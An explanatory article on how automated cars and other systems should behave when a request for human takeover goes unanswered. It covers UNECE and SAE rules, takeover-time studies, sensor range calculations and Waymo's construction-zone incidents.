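# What automated systems do when a request for human help goes unanswered

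## What happens when an automated system asks for help

Many automated systems do routine work on their own and ask a person for help when they meet a situation they cannot handle or a decision they may not make alone. That person may be a driver, a pilot, a plant operator or whoever is using the software, and may answer late or never. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand how long the system should wait and what it should do if no one answers. Legislators face a similar choice when they decide what happens to an application that an authority leaves unanswered. Cars that hand control back to a driver are the best-documented case, largely because regulators have written into law both how long the car must wait and what it may do if the driver does not respond.

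Suppose an automated lane keeping system is driving a car at 50 km/h in heavy motorway traffic while the driver watches a film on the dashboard screen. Road works ahead have wiped out the lane markings, so the system signals the driver to take over. *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2020), a consultation paper from Britain's Department for Transport, describes what happens if the driver does not react. The film stops at once, and within four seconds the warnings grow stronger, with sounds and, for example, a vibrating seat. The driver has at least ten seconds to respond. After that, the hazard lights come on and the car brakes to a halt in its own lane. The system then switches off, leaving the car stopped with its lights flashing in a lane that other traffic is still using.

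The system called on the driver because the car was about to leave its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets the approval rules for these systems in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which confines them to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, at speeds up to 130 km/h. Some departures from the domain are predictable from the start of the trip, such as the motorway exit on the planned route, while others arise on the way, such as road works, bad weather, an approaching ambulance or a load falling off a truck. The system also issues a request if it has a fault, or if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. The regulation's term for the request is "transition demand", but researchers mostly write "takeover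 request".

### The timeline of an unanswered request

A request for help involves five moments: when trouble becomes detectable, when the system sends its request, when the human answers, when the system loses its last chance to rescue the situation by itself, and when harm occurs. Designers can choose when the system sends its request, and better sensors can detect trouble earlier, but the human may answer at any time after the request or not at all.

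An automated system may request help as soon as it detects a problem or much later. UNECE requires an immediate request when the system detects an unplanned event or a failure. The system detects a planned event long before it matters, so it has to select when to make the request.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handovers from car to driver. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking input, and time budget as the interval between the request and the system disengaging. A driver who has made a first input may not yet have the car under control, and a driver can take over quickly but badly. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of smells and sounds as reminders, divides the takeover into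 noticing the request, interpreting it, turning back to the road, choosing an action, carrying it out and steadying the car.

If no answer comes, the system needs a fallback, meaning whatever it does by itself in the human's place. A fallback takes time, so there is a last moment at which starting it still helps:

latest start of the fallback = time of harm − duration of the fallback

Take a tank that will overflow in ten minutes and an inlet valve that needs two minutes to close. The latest start is at minute eight. An operator who answers at minute seven is in time to decide; at minute nine the valve should already be moving. (Plant engineers have a name for the whole interval from the failure to the harmful event, the process safety time.)

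The waiting time for a moving vehicle is a little harder to calculate, because braking also delays the collision. In the driving-simulator experiment of *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), at TU Delft, the car travelled at 100 km/h and requested a takeover seven seconds, or 194 meters, before it would reach a crash site on the road ahead. Suppose that such a car has its own fallback and brakes at 4 m/s², the deceleration that UNECE sets as the normal ceiling for an automatic stop. It then needs 96 meters and almost seven seconds to stop. It can still wait about 3.5 seconds for the driver before braking, because it would have covered those 96 meters in only about 3.5 of the seven seconds at its original speed. For a speed v and a deceleration a, the time to subtract is v/2a.

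So the latest start falls roughly 3.5 seconds after the request. Braking at 5 m/s², the limit above which the regulation treats braking as an emergency maneuver, would push it back to 4.2 seconds. The driver would gain 0.7 seconds, at the price of a rougher stop. (Both sums assume brakes that bite at once.)

For a planned event, UNECE regulations require an automated driving system to request help early enough that, if the driver never responds, the vehicle will come to an automatic stop before the event begins.

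The latest start is the deadline for the system to begin its fallback. A driver can still take over after that point, and the UN rules allow this even during the automatic stop. But if the system hasn't begun the fallback by then, it depends entirely on the driver responding. Both figures used to calculate the deadline are uncertain, because the obstacle may be nearer than the sensors suggest and wet asphalt lengthens the stop. A careful designer therefore starts the fallback somewhat before the calculated limit, even though this shortens the time the system waits for the driver.

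### What a system can do without an answer

A system that gets no answer can carry on with the task as before, pause, move to a safer state, or proceed with its own plan. Proceeding with its own plan is bolder than carrying on, because the system takes the step it had asked the human about.

A case in *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) shows how these options differ. The text is an interview by the engineers' association SAE International with Barbara Wendling, who chairs its committee on driving automation terms. A driverless vehicle comes up behind a double-parked car and can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane, so it signals a person in the fleet's operations center. Wendling describes what happens when that person helps. If nobody replies, the vehicle can't continue in its lane because the parked car blocks it, but it can wait and hold up the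 street, retreat and look for a parking space, or cross the line unaided.

Pausing suits a software agent that waits for approval before it edits a file. If the user comes back after an hour, the file is unchanged and only the hour has been lost. A car that stops on a motorway blocks a lane, and the Department for Transport worried that another vehicle might run into it from behind. An airliner cannot pause, because its wings need forward speed to keep it in the air. It can circle, but circling burns fuel and only postpones the deadline.

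Under the UN rules, the system must keep driving just after it requests help. It may slow down but must not normally stop. This is sensible before the latest start, because a driver who responds takes over a car that is moving steadily in its lane. After that point, continuing to drive carries the car into the trouble that prompted the request.

A car moves to a safer state through a minimal-risk maneuver, an automatic procedure that ends in a minimal-risk condition. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, defines the condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and lists a driver's failure to respond among the reasons for it. ISO (2024), in a standard for these maneuvers, separates stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder. Draft guidance for new UN rules, which use the term "mitigated risk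 condition", adds leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. These end states differ considerably in risk, and the safer ones are harder for the car to reach. To stop on a shoulder, for example, it must detect the shoulder, find a gap in the traffic and steer across.

A system that proceeds with its own plan risks little if somebody can undo the result. An agent that edits a file and keeps the old version risks almost nothing, while one that deletes the only copy risks losing the file. A vehicle that crosses a double yellow line into the path of a truck risks lives. Sometimes, though, a system has no alternative to proceeding. An aircraft, for example, has to land eventually, even if nobody has approved the runway.

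What happens after an unanswered request depends heavily on whether the setting has a state in which the system can wait without doing damage, and whether the system can reach it in time.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

Engineers faced this kind of problem long before self-driving cars, when they had to decide what a machine should do after one of its parts breaks. An unanswered request has a similar effect even if nothing is broken, because the design relied on a human who has not responded.

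*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) collects definitions from the car industry, computing, nuclear safety and spaceflight. The clearest pair comes from Hermann Kopetz, who writes on real-time computer systems. A system is fail-safe if it can detect a failure and quickly reach a safe state. It is fail-operational if it keeps providing at least minimal service despite the failure. Kopetz adds that the safe state is a condition of the thing under control, not of the computer. A steering computer that shuts down after an error may itself be harmless, but the car it was steering is in serious danger.

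By these definitions, an agent that stops before it edits a file is fail-safe, and this is easy to achieve. An airliner's essential systems have to be fail-operational because an airliner in flight has no safe state to fall back to. Cars are harder to classify. A car can be fail-safe in the sense that it can stop, but part of it must remain operational until it reaches a safe state. Stopping in the lane takes several seconds of working brakes, and reaching the shoulder takes working sensors and steering as well.

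The terms for how a system responds to a fault are not settled. Stolte and colleagues found that some automotive publications call a system fail-operational if it keeps working just long enough to reach a safe state, while others reserve the term for a system that continues its normal operation despite the fault. Some authors use "fail-degraded" for a system that continues with reduced performance. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls a component fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation, a condition that deserves wider use. For example, stopping in the lane when a driver doesn't respond may be reasonable in a slow-moving traffic jam, but it is more dangerous on a fast road at night.

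### Who has to provide the fallback

For cars, ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), also known as SAE J3016, classifies the division of labor between driver and system into levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Only Levels 2, 3 and 4 are relevant to unanswered requests. A level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so a car can operate at several levels during one trip.

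At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver supervises throughout and must be ready to step in with or without notice. Wendling gives the example of General Motors' Super Cruise, a hands-free system that monitors the driver's face with a camera. She explains that it does this because it does not guarantee a warning every time something goes wrong. A Level 2 driver therefore cannot rely on the car to request help.

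At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within its operational design domain. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may look away but must answer the system's requests. The motorway car with the film on its screen is at this level. At Level 4 the system provides its own fallback, so no passenger needs to respond. The standard's example is a feature that drives within a marked-off part of a city center.

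The difference between Level 3 and Level 4 is less clear than it sounds, because a Level 3 car may also stop by itself. The standard shows a Level 3 car stopping in its lane after the user fails to act. In SAE International's interview, Wendling says the difference is whether the maker can guarantee that the car will reach a minimal-risk condition every time. A Level 3 car may pull over if a shoulder is available, but it may not manage to on a bridge without shoulders, so its maker can't make that guarantee. She also rejects the idea that a Level 3 car can hand its driver an emergency. The car has to deal with anything urgent before it hands over control.

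An essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) argues that the standard's wording undermines this distinction. If a minimal-risk condition is whatever stop a given system can achieve, then a system that can only stop in its lane achieves one every time. It would therefore count as Level 4, and no system would be left in Level 3. The essay proposes judging a stop by what the road and the rest of the vehicle allow. A driveshaft that breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard that closes the road justifies stopping in the lane. If a collision with a deer knocks out the sensors, stopping in the lane counts as a failure, even if the damaged system can do no better, because a working system would have reached the shoulder.

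The essay acknowledges a drawback, which is that someone has to define where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, and a brake actuator could belong to either. This makes the standard harder to draft, but it does not weaken the main point. When a driver fails to respond, a Level 3 car will probably stop, but its maker has not promised that it will stop somewhere safe.

A draft UN Regulation on automated driving may narrow this gap. It distinguishes features that need a fallback user from those that do not. SAE International's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the accompanying guidance, would have both kinds aim to stop in a safe and lawful place once the vehicle leaves its domain. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying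 agreement object within six months.

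## How long drivers take to take back control

Any rule about how long a Level 3 car should wait for its driver depends on an estimate of how long drivers take to respond. A meta-analysis of 129 studies, mostly done in simulators, found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to make a first deliberate action, counting only those who responded. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) wrongly describes this average as the minimum time a driver needs to regain control safely.

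### From the signal to the first input

A driver who is reading a phone when the request comes has to notice the signal, decide what to do, put the phone down, and bring hands and feet back to the controls. These steps overlap, since the driver can look at the road while reaching for the wheel.

Drivers usually look up quickly but take longer to put their hands on the wheel. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists an experiment in which drivers were reading a magazine when their lane split in two, with no other traffic around. Their eyes returned to the road after 1.3 to 1.4 seconds, and their hands reached the wheel after 5.7 to 7.8 seconds. The response time from this experiment could therefore be given as under two seconds or over five, depending on whether it is measured by eyes or hands.

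Researchers commonly end the measurement once the driver has turned the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. Others use a threshold for steering acceleration, or count a press on the button that switches the automation off. Liang and colleagues trace part of the confusion to an ISO standard that ends the interval at "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take this to mean hands back on the wheel, while others take it to mean the first meaningful steering or braking. The time drivers need to get their hands ready changes little between scenarios, so a study that measures only this will miss most of the effect of a difficult scene. *Research on Takeover Safety* uses "takeover time" for a different interval, the one between the driver's takeover and the collision.

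The usual thresholds also don't show why the driver moved, since a startled tug turns the wheel past 2 degrees as easily as a deliberate lane change does.

### What the meta-analysis measured

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 mean takeover times from studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Each is the average for a group of people under one set of conditions. The means range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, of which they used about a third.

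The team analyzed these averages in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of one factor but leaves only 4 to 17 studies for each comparison. They also correlated 18 features of the experiments with the averages across all studies. This uses far more data but mixes the effects of different factors, because studies that differ in one respect usually differ in others. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that estimates the effects of all the factors at once and gives each study its own baseline.

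The table shows the main effects on average takeover time. The model's baseline is 2.15 seconds, for a Level 3 car that issues an audible request in an urgent situation, with no other traffic to consider and a driver looking at a screen that is not handheld.

| Change in conditions | Difference within studies | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, or low instead of high urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
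| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Signal with sound instead of without | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | not included |

The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so each factor multiplies the total instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. Holding a device lengthens the takeover by 26 percent, other traffic by 20 percent, and low urgency by 59 percent. A driver with a phone in hand, in traffic, whose car requests a takeover well before any danger, would on average take 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 × 1.59, or about 5.2 seconds. That is almost twice the headline figure, even though nothing about the driver is unusual.

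Drivers respond more slowly to less urgent requests partly by choice. They use some of the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so a long takeover time does not necessarily mean the driver could not have acted sooner. Handheld devices slow drivers for a more physical reason. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than perceiving and processing the request. They recommend banning handheld tasks wherever urgent takeovers can occur, and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

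The figure for sound needs more caution because it rests on five or fewer studies. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers on a phone call took 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual signal, 2.32 seconds to a sound, and 2.15 seconds to a visual signal combined with vibration. Although these times differ by only a few tenths of a second, a purely visual request is a poor choice because a driver who is looking elsewhere may miss it.

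Earlier exposure matters more for interpreting the averages. Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they took over, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions. Morando, Victor and colleagues (2019) warn that randomizing the order of the trials only partly removes this carryover. A car owner who hears the request for the first time in months has had no such practice and will probably take longer than the published averages.

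Age had no consistent effect, even though some of the studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers make up for slower reactions with more caution, for instance by taking over promptly when they could have waited or by getting less absorbed in other tasks. In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds to take over and younger ones took 3.61, while another experiment found no significant difference. Neither result strongly supports an age limit for these cars.

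Later reviews have added factors without settling how large their effects are. Liang and colleagues count 23 determinants of takeover time, many of them interrelated. A meta-regression of 51 studies found that each additional second of time budget was associated with a 1.8 percent longer takeover, which fits the earlier work. But it also found longer takeover times for urgent requests and shorter ones in heavy traffic, while Zhang and colleagues report the opposite in both cases. Their traffic result looks more reliable because it also appears in experiments that vary only the traffic. In one such experiment, young drivers without a secondary task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic.

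### Test drivers on public roads

Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. The main evidence from public roads comes from California, where companies that test automated vehicles must report each time the automation disengages. In early reports, they also had to state how long the driver took to take control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019).

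*Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) analyzed the first of these reports. After a system failure, Google's drivers took 0.83 seconds on average to take over, and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84 seconds. *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019) extended the analysis to tests up to 2017, covering 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues used these figures to calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis.

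The gap may mean that real cars and simulators give different results, as Liang and colleagues infer, but the drivers also differed. Google's test drivers had formal training, stayed constantly alert, and were told to take control as often as they felt necessary. Their job was largely to wait for the car to fail, whereas customers use a Level 3 car so they can do something else.

Simulator volunteers aren't typical customers either. They know they are in an experiment and often that a request is likely, and drivers who could anticipate the request responded about half a second faster. But nobody gets hurt in a simulator, which may remove some of the pressure to act quickly. In one study, drivers took an average of 4.56 seconds to complete the action in a simulator and 3.08 seconds in a Tesla on a closed track. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, however, the realism of the simulator made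 no significant difference. It is therefore uncertain whether simulator studies overestimate or underestimate how long ordinary owners take.

Dixit and colleagues expected owners to be slower than test drivers, and noted that people in an older study took about 0.27 seconds longer to brake in their own cars than in test vehicles. They found that reaction times rose as a company's test fleet covered more miles, and attributed this to growing trust. The correlations were weak, at 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in reaction times.

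### When the driver has control but not yet command

A fast takeover can be a poor one. Drivers react faster in urgent situations, and in some experiments that gave them little time, they braked or steered harshly. In the 51-study meta-regression, shorter takeover times were associated with stronger acceleration, more weaving within the lane, and a moderately higher crash rate. Much of this may reflect the danger of the situation, but designers still shouldn't treat a low average takeover time as a goal.

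Favaro and colleagues tested how well 40 drivers regained control in a simulator built around a real BMW. The automation sounded the alarm and disengaged at the same moment, at the start of an S-shaped curve. In 69 percent of cases the car unintentionally left its lane, yet all but one participant described their takeover as successful. The largest drift averaged 3 feet at 55 mph and 6.5 feet at 65 mph. Half the participants said they had not seen the warning icon. About a third of those who had first steered and accelerated later believed they had braked. A Level 3 car should give more notice, so the rate of lane departures does not apply to it. The drivers' poor judgment of their own performance is more worrying, because it suggests that asking drivers whether they are in control is an unreliable check.

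Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, measured how long drivers take to settle after taking control. They combined two simulator studies, covering 58 drivers and 704 takeovers on city roads. The drivers played a puzzle game on a smartphone until the car asked them to take over, normally five seconds before the automation would become unavailable. The researchers divided the drive into short windows and looked for the point at which each measurement stopped changing significantly.

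The share of time drivers spent looking away from the road settled about 2 seconds after the takeover. Pupil size, used as a measure of mental load, took 6 seconds, steering took 8, and speed took 8 to 10. Heart rate took more than 10 seconds, and skin conductance, a sign of arousal, had not settled when the measurements ended. These times start at the takeover, not the request, so if a driver needs 2.7 seconds to take over and another 8 for the steering to settle, almost 11 seconds have passed since the request. Gruden and colleagues argue that the time budget should cover both the takeover and the settling, though their own five-second warning was too short for this.

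Even these figures may be too favorable, because they show when the average across all drivers settled, not when the slowest drivers did. Gruden and colleagues review three earlier experiments in which drivers said "stable" once they felt fully able to drive. The mean times were 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. In another study, about a quarter of the drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes after the takeover.

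### Drowsy and sleeping drivers

A Level 3 driver has to stay available, but automation makes it harder to stay awake. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* (2021) compared people who supervised a self-driving car with people who drove manually, all on their usual sleep schedules. Those who supervised felt sleepier, nodded off more often, and reacted more slowly.

Drowsiness and sleep seem to affect takeover time quite differently. A test with 31 drivers on a German motorway found no statistically significant effect of drowsiness, although a sample that small could miss a moderate one. Zhang and colleagues found that closed eyes before the request added 1.19 seconds, but they based this estimate on very few studies.

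*Sleep inertia in automated driving* (Wörle, Metz and Baumann, 2021) found that drivers who had been asleep were worse at taking over and drove worse afterwards. The study used electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity, to confirm that they were asleep. According to *Resync* (2021), which summarizes the group's work, sleep slowed reactions by about 3 seconds, drivers given 15 seconds to take over drove significantly worse, and 60 seconds should be enough.

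Two more recent studies report much longer times. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), 24 participants took 16.4 seconds on average to switch the automation off. That average covers all the drives, and in almost half of them the participant was awake just before the request, so it doesn't show how long a sleeper needs. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode* (2025), Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues let nine people take over after a nap without time pressure. They took a minute and a half on average and about three and a half minutes at most. The contrast with the 60 seconds in *Resync* is smaller than it looks, because Wörle's group studied how much time is enough, while Diederichs and colleagues measured how long people take when they aren't hurried.

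### Why a fixed limit misses some drivers

Takeover times are right-skewed, with most of them short and a minority far longer than average. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and standard deviation of takeover times across 397 groups. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore also tend to make takeover times vary more, and a time limit set at the mean plus a fixed margin will be too short for more drivers in those conditions.

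In the experiment mentioned above, the older drivers who were reading had a mean time of 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a symmetrical bell curve, about 7 percent of them would need more than seven seconds and 0.1 percent more than ten. A lognormal curve, a common right-skewed shape, gives 8 percent and 1.2 percent for the same mean and standard deviation. The two curves almost agree at seven seconds but differ by a factor of twelve at ten. An experiment with 20 participants, a typical size in this field, cannot show which curve is right.

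Neither curve includes people who never responded, because the experiments' published means left out participants who failed to react at all. This is reasonable for a study of how fast people take over, but it removes the cases that matter most to a designer deciding what the car should do when the driver doesn't answer. Zhang and colleagues say that their results cannot show which time budget is safe, because accidents may come from extreme cases such as a sleeping driver.

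Rare, very slow responses barely affect the average. If one request in a thousand reaches a sleeping driver who needs 90 seconds, and the others take 2.72 seconds on average, the overall mean rises by less than a tenth of a second. Extending a ten-second limit to fifteen would give some drivers who were reading enough time to respond, but the sleeping driver would still miss it by more than a minute.

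## How far ahead the system must foresee trouble

A car can wait longer for a driver to respond only if it detects the trouble sooner. At 130 km/h, it travels 36 meters for every extra second it waits. A rule that gives the driver ten seconds therefore also affects how far ahead the car's sensors, maps or other sources of information must reach.

### Planned, unplanned and imminent events

UNECE distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks. It also defines a third class, imminent collision risk, which exists when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision.

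For a planned event, the system must request help early enough that it can still stop the vehicle automatically if no one responds. For an unplanned event, it must request help as soon as it detects the event. When a collision is imminent, there is no time for a request, so the system must carry out an emergency maneuver itself, braking fully if necessary, and it may also swerve. If the driver grabs the wheel during the maneuver, the system may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. After the maneuver, the system continues driving.

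The same event can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what information the car has. Suppose a road crew schedules a lane closure a week ahead. For a car with an up-to-date map, the closure is a planned event. For a car without that information, it is an unplanned event, detected when the sensors pick up the first cones. If a truck hides the cones until the last moment, the closure becomes an imminent collision risk.

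### The distance that ten seconds takes

The road that the system needs is the distance it covers during the ten-second wait plus the distance it covers while braking at the normal ceiling of 4 m/s²:

distance = v × 10 s + v² / (2 × 4 m/s²)

At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the car travels 167 meters while it waits and another 35 meters while it brakes. At 130 km/h, it travels 361 meters while it waits and another 163 while it brakes. The table gives the totals, along with the distances for stopping without a wait. All of these figures assume that the brakes act immediately.

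| Speed | Stop at 5 m/s², no wait | Stop at 4 m/s², no wait | Ten-second wait, then stop at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 28 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 77 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 130 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The car's sensors must detect trouble far enough ahead for the car to stop, but no rule requires them to reach the distances in the last column, which allow for a ten-second wait before braking. UNECE requires the manufacturer to base the system's top speed on its forward detection range, the distance at which it can reliably recognize a target even after years of wear. The system must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or in front of a blocked lane at any speed it operates at. At 130 km/h, stopping takes 163 meters with gentle braking and less with hard braking.

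Long-range car radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) reach roughly 200 to 300 meters in good conditions. At 60 km/h, a system that recognizes a stationary obstacle at 250 meters can wait almost 13 seconds before it has to start a gentle stop, so the full ten seconds fit. At 100 km/h it can wait 5.5 seconds, and at 130 km/h only 2.4 seconds. The last figure is shorter than the average takeover time in the simulator studies, so more than half of all drivers might still be reaching for the wheel when the car has to brake.

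At motorway speeds, the system has to deal with a blocked lane by itself unless something other than its own sensors has warned it. The regulation allows this, because the ten-second minimum delays only the minimal-risk maneuver. The car can still brake for an obstacle in its path, even to a standstill, so a driver who responds after eight seconds may take over a car that has already stopped.

The rules allow the car to slow down early, which greatly shortens the distance it needs. If a car at 130 km/h slows at 2 m/s² from the moment of the request, it travels 261 meters in the ten seconds. It is then doing 58 km/h and can stop in another 32 meters. The total falls from 524 meters to about 294, which a very good sensor might cover. The drawback is that the driver behind comes up on a car moving at less than half the usual speed, for a reason that driver may not be able to see.

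Some events don't block the road but still make it harder for the car to keep driving while it waits for the driver. If the lane markings disappear, the car won't hit anything at the point where they end, but it has to steer without them until the driver answers. At 130 km/h, that can mean a few hundred meters. UNECE expects a car that is stopping without visible markings to choose its path from the surrounding traffic and the layout of the road.

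Heavy rain shortens the sensors' range and lengthens the car's stopping distance, so the system has to lower its maximum speed. On a dry road, dropping from 130 to 100 km/h cuts the stopping distance by 150 meters.

Other drivers can leave even less time. UNECE requires a car travelling 36 km/h faster than a vehicle cutting in from the next lane to avoid hitting it if the collision is at least about 1.2 seconds away when the other vehicle enters the lane. Few people could put down a phone and brake in that time. UNECE's formula divides the speed difference by twice 6 m/s² and adds 0.35 seconds, and it applies only if the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

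### Knowing what the sensors cannot see

Maps and messages from outside can give the car far more notice than its sensors can. If a car at 130 km/h learns of a lane closure one kilometer ahead, it can wait 23 seconds for the driver and still stop gently. The message might come from a map service, a roadside transmitter, another vehicle that has just passed the spot or, in California, the authorities. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary exclusion zones that officials can send to manufacturers when public safety requires it. Automated vehicles must then stay out of the zone, and those already inside must leave. This should work well for a fire or a police operation, but officials may never declare a zone for routine overnight roadworks.

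One way to measure a system's foresight is to count its transitions by class. Suppose a car records 100 events in a month, of which 70 are planned, 27 are unplanned and 3 are emergency maneuvers. The manufacturer then adds roadworks to the map, and over the same routes the counts change to 85, 13 and 2. The car now gives its driver proper notice of 15 more events, although the road is no safer. UNECE requires these cars to carry a data recorder from which investigators can reconstruct the exchanges between system and driver, so the data for such counts should exist.

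The planned share can rise, however, without any improvement in the system. For example, a commuter who leaves the motorway twice a day adds two planned events to the record every day. Counting unplanned events and emergencies per thousand kilometers avoids this problem, although comparisons still only make sense between similar roads. More seriously, the count leaves out every event that the system never recognized. A car that drives into a closed lane as though it were open makes no request and records no transition, so the record overstates its foresight.

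Something similar happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where workers and equipment were present. Three Waymo cars had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame the week before. The order was also partly a response to a second incident, in which a Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo said there was no collision on Route 101 and nobody was hurt, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

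Waymo explains more about the cause of earlier incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to the US road safety regulator in July. The report covers 3,871 automated driving systems. On two days in April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that had been planned in advance. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes under construction. According to the filing, the software failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

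The Phoenix closures were scheduled, so with better information the system could have planned for them. The Bay Area cases are harder to fix with a map. If the software detects the cones but treats another hazard as more important, extra range won't help. Waymo's remedy addressed both problems. It improved recognition, changed the software's priorities, added measures to identify planned closures, and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. Slowing down is sensible because it gives the software more time to determine whether the car is in one. Every affected vehicle had the new software by the end of June, but the DMV judged in November that the problem persisted.

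Neither the order nor the filing gives the number of closures the cars handled correctly, so we can't calculate a failure rate, but they do show a limit of self-monitoring. UNECE requires a system to check itself continuously for faults and to confirm its detection range, for example by having detected at least one object at or beyond the maker's declared distance since the trip began. These checks can catch a dirty or failing sensor early enough to trigger a timely request, but they can't show that the software will correctly interpret a row of cones. Potter reports that before the cars return to the freeway, Waymo must prove to the DMV that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

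### How much time to give the driver

When the system has enough notice, its designers have to decide how much warning to give the driver. Many simulator experiments use a time budget of seven seconds, a convention that goes back to *"Take over!"* by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013). They compared budgets of five and seven seconds and found that drivers with five seconds decided faster but generally drove worse.

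*Adaptive Time Budgets*, the TU Delft experiment with the crash site ahead, looked more closely at what happens after the driver takes control. The researchers tested 57 people in nine scenarios, combining three levels of traffic with three levels of a memory task. For the task, participants watched a moving blue box and pressed a button when it returned to an earlier position. When the request came, they had to stop the task, steer into the left lane, pass the crash and move back. The budget was always seven seconds, so a driver who took over after two seconds had five left. The researchers call this remaining time the takeover buffer.

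Nobody crashed, but drivers with longer buffers did better on all six measures, including how hard they braked and how risky the takeover felt. Results were best with buffers of about five to six seconds. Heavier traffic made every measure worse, while the memory task had little effect on braking or steering. Even the drivers with the longest buffers tended to say they wanted more time.

The researchers didn't vary the buffer themselves. The total time was fixed at seven seconds, so only people who took over within one second had a six-second buffer. People with longer buffers were therefore also those who reacted faster, and they may simply be better at avoiding a crash. The experiment also couldn't show much about buffers beyond six seconds, since almost nobody can take over in less than a second. Five and six seconds gave nearly identical results, which fits the idea that extra time stops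 helping at that point but doesn't establish it.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* proposes that the car should predict each takeover time and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer added to the predicted takeover time is 6.35 seconds if that time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Both values come from drivers' answers about how much more or less time they would have liked. A driver who needs two seconds therefore gets a time budget of 8.35 seconds. Drivers holding a phone in traffic needed about 5.2 seconds on average, which gives a budget of 10.5 seconds.

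The rule's time budget drops partway through its range. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, while one who needs 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40. Giving the slower driver almost a second less is hard to justify on safety grounds. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the preferred budgets, 0.86 times the median takeover time plus 6.14 seconds. A designer would probably do better to use that line, since it has no such drop.

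In a first check, the stepped rule matched the drivers' preferred budgets with an average error 13 percent smaller than that of a fixed seven-second budget. This was a weak comparison, because most of the drivers wanted more than seven seconds, and a fixed budget of nine might also have done better. The check also used preferences from the same experiment that had supplied the buffers, and no participant drove with an adaptive budget. The rule also depends on predicting takeover time well, and the drivers who need the most time, such as those who have fallen asleep, are the hardest to predict.

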